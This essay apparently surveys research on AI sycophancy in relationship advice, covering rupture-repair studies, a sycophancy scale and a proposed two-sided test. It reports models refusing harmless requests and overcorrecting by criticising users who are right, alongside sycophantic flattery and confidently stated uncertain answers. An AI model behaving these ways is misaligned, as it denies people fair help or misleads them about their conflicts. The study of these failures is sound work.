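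Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Opus 5, reports that the model performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on tests that included user wellbeing. The summary gives no separate result for relationship advice, but it says that in a surprising number of cases, Opus 5 confidently stated answers it was unsure of. This is a problem when an advisor has heard only one side of a conflict.

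### Repairing the conversation after a challenge

When a challenge upsets a user, the model has to repair the conversation. *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (Lee, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 with 22 mental health clinicians and trainees on 21 short written exchanges between a user and a chatbot. The exchanges were based on a manual for spotting alliance ruptures in therapy. In some, the user rejected a suggestion or complained about the chatbot, and in others the user gave in too easily.

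All three models chose the correct category out of six for every rupture, while the clinicians did so 73% of the time. However, "correct" meant matching the manual, and clinicians who knew this approach well matched it more often than the others (80% versus 64%). Clinicians also hesitated when a short text left room for doubt, and one pointed out that brief answers might just be how a client normally talks.

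The models did less well at repair. The clinicians rated their replies 2.99 out of 5 on average, with no reliable overall difference between the three models. Many thought the replies were a reasonable first step that didn't make things worse. But they complained that the models offered solutions too quickly, made assumptions about users' feelings instead of asking, and sounded scripted.

Nobody rated the clinicians' own repairs in the same way, so the score can't show that people would have done better. The clinicians also knew that AI had written the replies, and 8 of the 22 had a negative view of AI in counselling.

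They disagreed about how far a chatbot should go along with a user. One said that sycophancy helps because the user needs validation at that point, while another said that it "doesn't challenge thinking". Several found it acceptable for the chatbot to agree at first if it challenged the user later.

For the user with the silent sister, the clinicians' complaints suggest what to avoid. If the user writes, "You're just taking her side", a hurried reply would apologise and list three ways to contact her. A better one might be:

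> "I can see why it sounded that way. Which part felt unfair? I still don't know why she's gone quiet. What do you think I've missed?"

The reply asks about the objection before offering any solution, and it doesn't give up the point that the sister's reasons are unknown.

### How people react to disagreement

People seem to tolerate disagreement from an AI fairly well. In the live chats run by Cheng's team, participants trusted the disapproving AI only a little less than the agreeing one, and most of Claude's users didn't push back in conversations about relationships. But some of those users had heard nothing to object to, and others may have ended the conversation instead of objecting.

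In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) examined which parts of sycophancy people like. In three studies, 877 people read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot's behaviour. The researchers reduced their questions to eight, in three groups: uncritical agreement (supporting the user's view without disagreeing or questioning assumptions), obsequiousness (excessive flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement (enthusiasm for the conversation).

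The table shows how each correlated with readers' trust in the chatbot and with how empathetic they found it, in the second and third studies.

| | Trust | Perceived empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | −0.01 and 0.02 | 0.34 and 0.34 |
| Obsequiousness | −0.26 and −0.34 | 0.09 and −0.06 |
| Excitement | 0.24 and 0.25 | 0.45 and 0.45 |

Flattery was associated with lower trust, so a company might lose little by removing it. Agreement had no clear link with trust, but chatbots that agreed more seemed more empathetic. An assistant that agrees less might therefore seem colder but no less trustworthy.

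But these readers were judging someone else's conversation. A person in the middle of a quarrel may not notice flattery and may find disagreement more hurtful than an onlooker would.

The researchers also had three AI models apply the scale to 838 conversations. All three clearly separated sycophantic chatbots from less sycophantic ones. The test was easy because the researchers had instructed some chatbots to flatter and agree, and others to challenge the user's view. It didn't include a chatbot that agreed only when the user was right.

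### Contradicting users who are right

On Rehani and colleagues' scale, any disagreement lowers the sycophancy score, whether or not it is warranted. Suppose a woman has left a partner who hit her and asks whether she did the right thing. "Yes, you were right to leave" would count towards uncritical agreement, while "Have you considered his side?" would be scored as less sycophantic despite being terrible advice.

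Other measures have a similar gap. Anthropic's classifier allows for deserved praise, but the company's description of it doesn't mention counting undeserved criticism. In the warmth experiments, every belief users stated was wrong, so doubting them never counted against a model.

Measures like these can't show whether newer models now contradict people too often. This is worth checking because developers have been training models to be less sycophantic, but that training isn't evidence that developers have gone too far.

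A model could appear to improve while getting worse. Suppose researchers test three models on 100 users who were in the wrong and 100 who weren't.

| | Old model | New model with better judgment | New model that disagrees more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users in the wrong whom it approves of | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Users not in the wrong whom it criticises | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| Total mistakes | 45 | 25 | 50 |

Both new models give unwarranted approval half as often as the old model did, but one of them makes more mistakes overall, and some of the people it wrongly criticises may apologise unnecessarily. A test that counts only unwarranted approval would not detect this.

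Developers already check for both kinds of mistake in other areas. In its tests of harmful requests, Anthropic reports how often a model handles dangerous requests safely and how often it refuses harmless ones. Without the second measure, a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe. Tests of advice about conflicts also need to measure both kinds of mistake.

A suitable test could use matched cases that differ in one decisive fact. Researchers would write a full record of a quarrel, including what each person knew and did, and ask a panel to agree on who was at fault. They would then change the decisive fact, have the panel judge again, and write the user's message for each version. For example, the user could say in both messages that they missed their sister's birthday dinner because of work, and that she has stopped replying and is being unfair. One message would add, "I'd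 told her in March that I couldn't come, and she said that was fine." The other would add, "I'd promised to come, and I only texted the next morning."

A good assistant tells the first user that, based on their account, missing the dinner wasn't wrong, and tells the second that they should have let her know. Reassuring both users would be sycophantic, and criticising both would be an overcorrection.

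The test would also need messages that omit the decisive fact. In the best reply to these, the assistant would say it can't tell and ask a question that would reveal the fact. Without such cases, a model trained to do well on the test would learn to give a verdict every time. Researchers should also write each case from the sister's side, as ELEPHANT does with its disputes, so that a model can't succeed by always favouring the user or always favouring the absent person.

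Some of the simulated users should then push back, half by only expressing annoyance and half by supplying a new fact that changes the answer. A score that only rewarded holding firm would penalise an assistant for correctly changing its answer in response to the new fact. Other users should blame themselves for a controlling partner's behaviour, to test whether the assistant just agrees. Judges should score sympathy separately from the verdict, so that they don't overlook a bad verdict because it is kindly worded or mistake kindness for a bad verdict.

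Even a model that passed a test based on written cases might not help users make up with the people they quarrelled with, since such a test can't measure what users do next. Anthropic has proposed interviewing people after they receive guidance from Claude. An interviewer could ask users whether they contacted the other person and how it went, and could also interview the other person if they agreed.
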